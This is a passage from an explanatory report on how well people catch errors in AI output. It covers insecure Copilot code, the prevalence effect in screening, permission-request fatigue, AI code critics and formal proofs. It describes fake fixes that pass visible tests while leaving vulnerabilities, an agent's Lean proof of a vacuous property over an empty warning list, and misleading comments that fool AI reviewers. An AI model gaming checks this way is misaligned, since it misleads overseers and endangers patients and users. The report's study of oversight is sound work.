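The developers rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in their requests, but five had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review the finished code, got several recommendations and left the code unchanged. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and still got code that accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected that mistake when the developer asked it to double-check.

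The researchers then tried this themselves, returning to 38 saved conversations and asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of the outdated or unspecified standard and 42% of the missing name checks. But its responses never mentioned several safeguards missing from the Gmail programs, including one that stops an attacker from using an intercepted login code.

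An explicit request therefore helped Copilot much as an explicit instruction helped Braz and colleagues' reviewers. Both found flaws they had overlooked but could recognise, and missed the ones they couldn't. Neither the developers nor Copilot supplied the Gmail safeguards, which suggests that neither could recognise the need for them.

### Confidence and actual security

The developers in the Copilot experiment rated the security of their own code on each task, giving 88 ratings in total. None of the code was secure, but they agreed that it was in 62 ratings and disagreed in only 11. Unlike in Perry's experiment, the assistant had no clear effect on confidence. More people thought their code was secure with Copilot on the Gmail task, but fewer did on the connection task. Much of the overconfidence may therefore come from not knowing what secure code requires, with or without an assistant.

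Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 professionals between July 2023 and March 2024, who generally said that they mistrusted AI suggestions and checked them much as they would check a colleague's code. Such checks may still miss many flaws, since uninstructed reviewers found only 12% of the flaws in code with no AI involved.

Warnings may not be enough to change this. Biolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame people's reliance on the chatbot. A developer warned only that AI code may be insecure may still not know that MD5 is the problem.

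### Old models and current ones

All of these user studies tested outdated models. Perry and Sandoval used versions of Codex, and even the 2026 experiment with professionals used GPT-4o. The best-known figures for insecure code are older still. Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions on security-sensitive tasks contained vulnerabilities. A 2023 replication, which Klemmer and colleagues cite, found that the share had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. Both studies chose tasks where a flaw was likely, so their figures would have overstated the rate of flaws in everyday code even then.

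None of these studies gives a rate of security flaws for the models developers use at the end of 2026. The rate fell between the two Copilot studies, so the old rate may no longer hold, but we can't work out the current rate from that fall. A useful figure would come from the kinds of changes teams actually make, with tests that try to attack the code as well as check that it works.

Biolo and colleagues are preparing an experiment of this kind on repairing vulnerable code. It uses hidden security tests to detect "fake fixes", which make a program pass its visible tests without removing the vulnerability. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 repairs made without AI were fake fixes, compared with none of the 16 made with AI. The researchers had expected more fake fixes with AI, but the pilot was too small to show whether they were wrong. It also used GPT-4o mini, another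 old model.

The experiments on reviewers should go out of date more slowly, because they measure what people notice in code rather than what a model writes. If a newer model put a security flaw in 5% of sensitive changes, and reviewers never rejected a sound change, the share of approved changes that were flawed would depend on how many flawed ones the reviewers caught. It would be 4.4% if they caught 12%, as they did when not told to look for security problems, and 2.4% if they caught 54%, as they did when told to.

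Even that may be optimistic if better models stop making the textbook mistakes first. The remaining flaws would be more like the negative number in the vacation program, which most reviewers missed even after a warning.

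## Workload, speed and rare errors

A reviewer may miss a fault because they don't know enough to recognise it, or because they know enough but don't look for it. In a study by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found far more security flaws when told to look for them, which suggests that many had the knowledge but weren't looking.

A doctor with a full inbox may know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin and still approve an AI draft that overlooks this. He might do so because the last two hundred drafts were fine, because he is tired, or because checking the draft properly would take as long as writing the reply himself.

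### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts the original experiment, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005. Volunteers searched images of luggage for targets. When prevalence, the share of bags that contained a target, fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed quadrupled.

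The leading explanation for why people miss rare targets is that when nearly every search finds nothing, they stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they call something a target. Some misses may also be slips, in which a person who has pressed "nothing here" hundreds of times presses it again before they finish looking.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not clearly change. This matches the change from reviewer A to the more lenient A in the earlier table. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The average shift is probably an overestimate, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

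The rarity of each kind of target also matters. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A doctor who corrects a clumsy sentence in every tenth draft may therefore still miss a drug interaction that comes up once in a thousand drafts.

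### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best test with working professionals. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workflow showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

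The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. These radiologists could recognise the cancers, so most of the misses in the clinic were not due to a lack of knowledge.

Rarity may not explain the whole difference, though. False alarms rose only from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, and that rise could be due to chance. By the earlier formula, sensitivity rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, so the radiologists seem to have been somewhat better at the task in the laboratory, as well as more willing to raise an alarm. They knew they were in a study and had no other work to do in that session. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because they would expect radiologists to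 try harder with patients who seemed real.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) added AI to a similar comparison. The study used screening mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read the mammograms in pairs and discussed any that either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it.

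| | Women with cancer recalled or flagged | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists found more cancers than the original readers and raised far more false alarms, as one would expect if they had noticed how common cancer was. But they also lacked the earlier images and medical history that the original readers could consult, so prevalence is not the only difference between the first two rows.

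Seeing the AI's output then moved their decisions back towards its threshold, which the researchers had set to match ordinary screening. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. After seeing its output, individual readers changed a suspicious reading to a clear one 168 times, and a clear reading to a suspicious one only six times. About a third of the 168 changes were for women who had cancer. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, a reader who had correctly suspected one could be led to dismiss it. The average time for the two readings of an examination also fell, from 21 seconds to 13.

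### What happens as the AI improves

The prevalence effect implies that a better AI can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose the share of faulty drafts at the clinic falls from 5% to 0.5%, and reviewer A becomes more lenient in response, catching 33% of faulty drafts instead of 60%.

Out of 1,000 drafts, A used to catch 30 faulty ones and miss 20. Now A catches fewer than two and misses just over three. Patients are much safer, almost entirely because the AI has improved. It produces a tenth as many faulty drafts as before, but the number that reach patients has fallen only about sixfold. A's review also falls further below the break-even point.

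A's leniency isn't necessarily careless. When faults are rare, most suspicions are false alarms, and A now rejects about 10 sound drafts per 1,000 instead of 48. Evans and colleagues likewise think that caution about reporting rare events is sensible in most of life, but may not be when it means missing a cancer.

None of these experiments had people approve AI drafts, so the size of the effect on sign-off is uncertain. Laboratories often tell people after every trial whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this makes the shift larger. A doctor rarely gets such prompt feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count milder cases as targets when clear ones became rare. A doctor who did the same might object to harmless wording. But the radiologists in the clinic had no immediate feedback on the cancers they missed, and they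 missed many more in the clinic than in the laboratory.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, but it also raised false alarms. Planting faults in the work that people review would rely on a similar principle.

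### Tiredness and speed

In breast screening, a simple remedy for reader fatigue made no difference to cancer detection. In an English trial of about 1.2 million women, published in 2016, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had some second readers go through each batch of mammograms in the opposite order from the first reader. If readers miss more towards the end of a batch, the two would then be least accurate on different women. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of women with the opposite order and 0.87% with the same order. Batches usually held only a few dozen women, so the trial provides little evidence about fatigue at the end of a very long day.

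Speed has a clearer effect in code review. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied several hundred programs whose developers had reviewed their own code before testing it. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. A 2,000-line pull request would take ten hours to review at 200 lines an hour, although an AI agent might write it in minutes. Reviewing someone else's code may take even longer.

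Requests for permission put a different kind of pressure on the reviewer, because each one interrupts other work. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the Spanish police officers, this doesn't show that they aren't looking, since most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They evidently do say no when a request seems to call for a decision, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not only because they found a fault.

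Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring a catch rate. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of permission requests. If testers refused safe commands at that same rate, their approval was close to a rubber stamp after 50 requests.

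The decline looks like fatigue, but it could also be a prevalence effect, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests is more tired and has also learned to expect harmless ones. People who reached 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. The testers weren't risking their own code, which probably made them less careful than someone whose files the command could delete.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had an interest in the outcome, and it did not report how often the check or the testers blocked safe commands. Many users were already avoiding the interruptions, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

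### When checking costs as much as doing

A reviewer spends time checking whether a draft is right and then fixing whatever is wrong. A better AI reduces the fixing, but a doctor still has to open the medication list to confirm that a reply about ibuprofen is correct.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth analysis, compared AI drafts sentence by sentence with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. It scored each draft by combining the share of the draft that the clinician could keep with the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested, those shares were 20% and 43%. The researchers estimated that the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by only 25–26%.

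However, much of that may reflect taste. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it would have saved 24% of the edits, which is no better than the AI. A doctor doesn't have to change a good enough draft just because they would have written it differently. The models are also more than a year old. In a newer comparison of 51 messages, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that drafts from two hospital-managed systems would need less editing than drafts from the tool built into the hospital's records software. They still had occasional concerns about the clinical advice.

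Some of the missing content was more than a matter of taste. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special adaptation did so in only 2% of their drafts. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Making that correction requires a doctor to think about the patient almost as if there were no draft.

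Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, thinks that editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. He guesses that the benefit would be substantial only if doctors edited less than 30%. He reports that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. These are one doctor's impressions, and the team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

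*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a New York study by Soumik Mandal and colleagues, measured response time using the computer logs of 75 health professionals over about ten months. They started from the AI's draft only 19.4% of the time. Their median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

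A saving of 24 seconds on one draft in five disappears if a professional spends six seconds looking at each of the other four. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered. People chose when to use a draft, so they may have chosen messages that were quicker to answer anyway.

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, 122 physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long to reply as before, and sent longer replies. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their burden was lighter. Editing may be less tiring than writing, even when it takes as long. In an early trial, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient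 Inbox Messages*, staff with AI drafts reported less emotional exhaustion but spent no less time on their messages.

Good drafts don't necessarily save reviewers time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, but reported no significant time savings because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything.

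An organisation that introduces AI drafts to save time may save little if reviewers check each draft against the evidence. If it saves a lot of time, the drafts may have been easy to verify or the reviewers may have stopped verifying them, and the time logs look the same in both cases.

### Signing without looking

At the American health insurer Cigna, the saving from using an algorithm to flag claims seems to have depended on doctors not checking them. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's algorithm flagged claims whose test or treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said.

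Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

The cost of checking explains why. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them. Batch denial let Cigna refuse these claims without paying for a review, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer who read the file found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

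Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. But if the former employees' account is right, the doctors couldn't use their medical knowledge to catch errors, because they had neither the file nor enough time.

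The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had much better rules, but in April 2026 it still filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court with citations that an AI tool had invented or got wrong. In a letter of apology to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explained that its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI. The training warns repeatedly about invented citations and tells lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The lawyers on this motion had not followed the policy, and the firm's separate citation review also missed the errors.

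The firm listed around three dozen errors, some of them clerical mistakes unrelated to AI, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. A citation takes far less effort to check than to produce, unlike a judgment about whether a patient's nausea might be due to pregnancy. Any lawyer at the firm would have known how to look up a case in a legal database and see within minutes whether it exists and contains the quoted words.

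The letter doesn't explain why nobody at Sullivan & Cromwell caught the errors. An urgent filing leaves little time, and each person may have relied on someone else to check. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Its lawyers had no special knowledge that Sullivan & Cromwell's lacked, but they stood to gain from finding a mistake.

Sometimes the person who signs has almost no chance to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he still took responsibility for its errors.

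## Aids that help or mislead the reviewer

An organisation that can't give its reviewers more time can try better tools. The clinic's software could prompt the doctor to enter his own answer before it shows him the draft, attach reasons to the draft, or have a second AI system search it for mistakes. A software team can also ask for a mathematical proof that a program has some property. In experiments, some aids have improved reviewers' decisions, others have made no difference, and one seems to have made wrong answers more persuasive.

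### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's, any disagreement marks a case that deserves a second look, as it does when two people read a mammogram without seeing each other's results.

Suppose 50 of the clinic's 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the doctor would give the right advice 90% of the time on his own. If his errors are unrelated to the AI's, he will disagree with 45 of the faulty drafts and 95 of the sound ones. About one in three of those 140 drafts is faulty, compared with one in twenty overall, so he knows where to spend extra time.

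He still has to decide whether his answer or the AI's is right. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people rejected 80% of the wrong answers they disagreed with and 66% of the right ones. At those rates, he would catch 36 of the 50 faulty drafts (72%) and reject 63 sound ones (6.6%). Faults would remain in 1.6% of the approved drafts, compared with 2.2% for reviewer A. But if the AI's errors fall mostly on hard questions, and he would get only 60% of those right himself, his catch rate would drop to 48%.

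Radiologists have long used programs that mark suspicious areas on an image. The marks appear either from the start or only after the radiologist has read the image alone. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that showing them from the start is riskier. In one study, a poor program used this way made radiologists worse at reading mammograms. In another, radiologists who saw the marks from the start read faster than those without the program but found a smaller share of the abnormalities. This study compared the program with no program, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done if they had seen the marks only after reading the images alone.

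Looking at the evidence before seeing the AI's suggestion may not be enough to keep reviewers from being misled. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, each suggestion was hidden behind a button, which radiologists tended to press in the second half of their time on a case. The radiologists still chose the right rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The software never made them record an answer before pressing the button, and a half-formed opinion is easy to drop when nobody has written it down.

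Judging first also takes up most of the time the draft was meant to save, and it may make good advice less helpful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all if they came later. The clinic might therefore hide the draft only when a mistake could do serious harm, for example when the patient takes a blood thinner.

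### Explanations that did not expose errors

An explanation could help reviewers catch more errors by letting them see that the AI's reasoning is bad. The Hospitalist reports that Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and saw an AI model's predictions with or without explanations.

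Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that a sound model's predictions raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. When the researchers used a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell significantly, and explanations did not restore it. Yet the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

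These clinicians presumably knew that weak bones don't cause pneumonia. But the explanation was a highlighted image, so to use it they had to work out which feature the highlighting stood for, decide that the feature was irrelevant, and discard a prediction that might have looked plausible.

A pilot mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had a similar result. In it, 92 radiologists rated 15 mammograms with an AI suggestion for each breast, and eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestions. Others could also open a heatmap, which colours the areas that supposedly influenced the AI's suggestion, and a third group could open both the heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. The explanations made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one,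 but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

Some radiologists also watched a video beforehand about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both. None of the videos made a significant difference either. This suggests that the awareness the EU's AI Act calls for may not help much, although a video about AI in general is weaker than a warning about a particular tool. The suggestions and heatmaps were artificial, and most of the radiologists had never used such a tool, so people who know how a real system behaves might do better.

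Even when an AI is useful, explaining its predictions may add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last gain could easily be due to chance.

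### Explanations in words

Language models can produce explanations in sentences, which should be easier to check than a coloured patch. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

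| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover both cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

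Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the diagnosis alone does not, because radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time whether or not they saw the reasoning. The reasoning seems mostly to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, so it lowered the false rejection rate and left the catch rate about the same.

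The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning also had more right answers to accept, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it didn't. After adjustment for this, they still did better than those who saw only the diagnosis. But in the cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

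Of the three formats, the list of five possibilities seems to have misled people. It looks like what a careful doctor would write, and because it looks complete, it may discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth. However, GPT-4 was wrong in more cases when it wrote lists, and the radiologists might have misdiagnosed some of those cases anyway. The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful.

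### When an explanation can be checked

An explanation helps the reviewer verify an answer if it contains a claim that is quicker to check than the original question. Suppose the ibuprofen draft comes with the note "the patient takes no blood thinners". The doctor can open the medication list and see within seconds that this is false. The note "ibuprofen is an effective treatment for knee pain" would be just as true for a patient on warfarin, so it can only make the draft more convincing without helping the doctor check it.

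A heatmap is somewhere in between. It shows the radiologist where to look but leaves them to interpret the spot, and it can draw attention away from the rest of the image. Jabbour's explanations were useful only to someone who would ignore an answer because the reason given for it was strange.

Spitzer and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. This hardly matters when the reviewer can check the claim. If the patient does take a blood thinner, the doctor should reject the draft, however the model produced it. But checking the stated reasons won't reveal what the model left out. If the patient mentioned black stools and the model overlooked them, its explanation probably won't mention them either.

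### A second model as critic

An AI critic is a second AI system that searches the first one's work for faults. In code review, the critic reads the change, its description and the surrounding project, then lists suspected bugs with the most serious first. The human reviewer decides which are real. This should help the reviewer catch faults they would otherwise have passed.

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues tests how well current critics find bugs, using 1,000 open-source changes with known bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half came to light later. Within its first five comments, the best critic, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 80% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. It found 72% overall, compared with 48% for a model released about five months earlier, and newer models may do better.

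The critic was therefore less likely to find a bug that people had missed. This may be because people and AI share some blind spots, but bugs that surface only after a merge may also be harder for anyone to see.

Together, the human reviewers and the critic found 82% of the bugs, but this figure combines the results of two separate reviews. Developers who read the AI's comments first may do worse, as in the experiment where AI-written reviews drew developers' attention to the lines mentioned in the reviews.

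Every change in the benchmark contained a bug, so it can't show how often a critic objects to sound code. The best critic made about six comments per change, and usually no more than one or two of them could have matched the known bug. The rest may have been false alarms or real problems that nobody had recorded. If one change in ten contains a serious bug and the developer reads the first five comments on every change, a catch rate of 72% means reading about 70 comments for each serious bug found. If most of the other comments are trivial, the developer may start to skim.

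False alarms can be much rarer when a critic reports only vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. External security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 91%. But a good critic can find faults much faster than people can confirm them, and by late May 2026 nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

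### Whether the critic makes the author's mistakes

A critic adds little if it shares the author's blind spots. Yang and colleagues looked at why critics fail, though they didn't test critics on code that the same model had written. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 96% of runs, commented on that file in 80%, and correctly identified the bug in only 56%. When they missed the bug, they had usually opened the right file but failed to recognise what was wrong.

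Some reviewing models were misled by what the author wrote about the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request description both said what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, and every model approved it. In the clinic's software, an agent that describes its fix as "handles database errors safely" could mislead a critic in the same way, even if the critic is a different model.

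Using several models didn't help much. A single review by one of the leading models found 57% of the bugs on average. Combining three reviews by that model raised this to 61%, and combining reviews by three different models of about the same strength gave 60%. The three models may miss many of the same bugs, or the model that merged the reviews may have dropped some of the good findings.

Critics might do better if they ran the code more often, since a misleading comment doesn't change what a program does. Running code made up only 8% of their steps. In one case, the best critic collected about 25 archived web pages, tested a feature of a video downloading tool on nine of them, and reported that it worked on only two. A developer can repeat such a test, so the finding is easy to check.

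### What a proof leaves for the reviewer

A machine-checked proof is a logical argument that a program has a stated property. It can cover every possible input, whereas a test shows what the program does with only one. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. If the checker accepts the proof, the reviewer doesn't need to read it, even if an AI wrote it. The reviewer does need to read the property, also called the specification, and ask whether it is what they want.

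In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude then proved that the 239 programs built from these tests would finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, as the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports, and in the process Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

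Nobody could have reviewed all 123 libraries by hand, but the property is much the same for each, so a person can check it once. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues more generally that, for some kinds of task, people can define once how to generate the specifications, and the human effort then stays constant as the code grows.

However, a property that suits 123 different libraries can't specify what each one is supposed to do. Three lines made the clinic's software return an empty medication list when the database was down. The original program crashed instead, so the dangerous new version would pass a no-crash proof that the original would fail. The code with the SQL injection flaw on the messages page would probably pass too, because the program keeps running normally while the attacker reads the messages. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults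 logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

A more specific property can also be wrong. Suppose the clinic wants a function that takes a patient's medicines and returns a warning for each dangerous interaction. An AI agent writes this in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs:

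```lean
def warnings (medicines : List String) : List String := []

theorem warnings_are_real (isReal : String → Prop) (medicines : List String) :
    ∀ w ∈ warnings medicines, isReal w := by
  simp [warnings]
```

The theorem is that every warning the function returns is for a real interaction. This sounds like a sensible requirement, and the proof is correct. The theorem holds because the function returns an empty list whatever the patient takes, and an empty list contains no false warnings. A patient on warfarin and ibuprofen therefore gets no warning that the two drugs interact.

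The property should also require that every real interaction among the patient's medicines appear in the list, and this function would fail that requirement. A reviewer can see this gap without understanding the proof, but only by thinking about what the function is supposed to do for the patient.

A specification can also contain an assumption that is never true. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that translated a deliberately false arithmetic statement into Lean. The statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. But the AI's version required x to be a whole number, and no whole-number power of 3 equals 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

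Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in showing that specifications need experts. But they cite several measurements by others. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements were valid Lean, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. Neither figure measures how many faulty specifications a human reviewer would catch, which is what an organisation that relies on proofs most needs to know.

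The reviewer also has to trust the mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. When researchers asked Claude to describe how one real system works, it produced something close to a textbook description of the underlying method, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual system. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by proving properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers this an improvement but points out that their description of the processor and of Linux still needs checking. He would name the proved properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

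Some of this checking can be automatic. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated functions from the main Python interpreter into Lean and tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. These tests would reveal differences between the translation and the original even if every AI involved had misread the code. But they don't check whether Python does what its users want.

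For the clinic, that last question is partly medical. A programmer can confirm that the function returns every interaction in the database, but might not realise that a doctor will read an empty list as "no medicines". A doctor would see that danger at once but probably can't read Lean, so someone has to translate the formal property into plain language without losing anything. The other aids also change which skills the reviewer needs, but don't remove the need for a competent reviewer. A doctor given an explanation has to know which claims to check, and a developer given a critic's list has to tell real bugs from false alarms and still look for what the critic missed.

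## Measuring whether a reviewer catches errors

When the doctor approves a draft, the clinic's software records his name, the time and the approval. The entry is the same whether he checked the medication list or clicked while talking on the phone. Even ten thousand entries wouldn't be enough to calculate his catch rate, because the log doesn't record which drafts had errors.

### What the usual records can show

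Some organisations also track how long each review takes. A very short time can prove that no real review took place, since nobody can read a patient's file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on the average claim. Longer times are much weaker evidence about the quality of a review. A specialist may spot an error in seconds, and a doctor who knows that the clinic is timing him can leave a draft open without reading it. The developers who started from ChatGPT's code review took longer on average than those who worked alone, but found no more of the planted issues.

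As with the discrepancy rates in radiology, very different reviewers can have the same override rate. Each of these three would agree with the AI 95% of the time, as the Spanish police did with VioGén:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Override rate | Faulty outputs approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.25% | 5% | 160 |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 190 |

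The last of these reviewers is a rubber stamp. A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret, because the rate may rise when the reviewer becomes more careful or when a software update makes the AI worse.

The override rate is more useful if the organisation knows from another source how often the AI is wrong. Reviewers have to override the AI to correct an error, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If VioGén had been wrong in 20% of cases, officers who overrode it in 5% of cases would have caught at most a quarter of its errors.

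Checking a reviewer's overrides would show how many were right, but not how many faulty outputs the reviewer approved. To find those, the organisation has to plant known faults or have someone else check the approved work.

### False threats in real luggage

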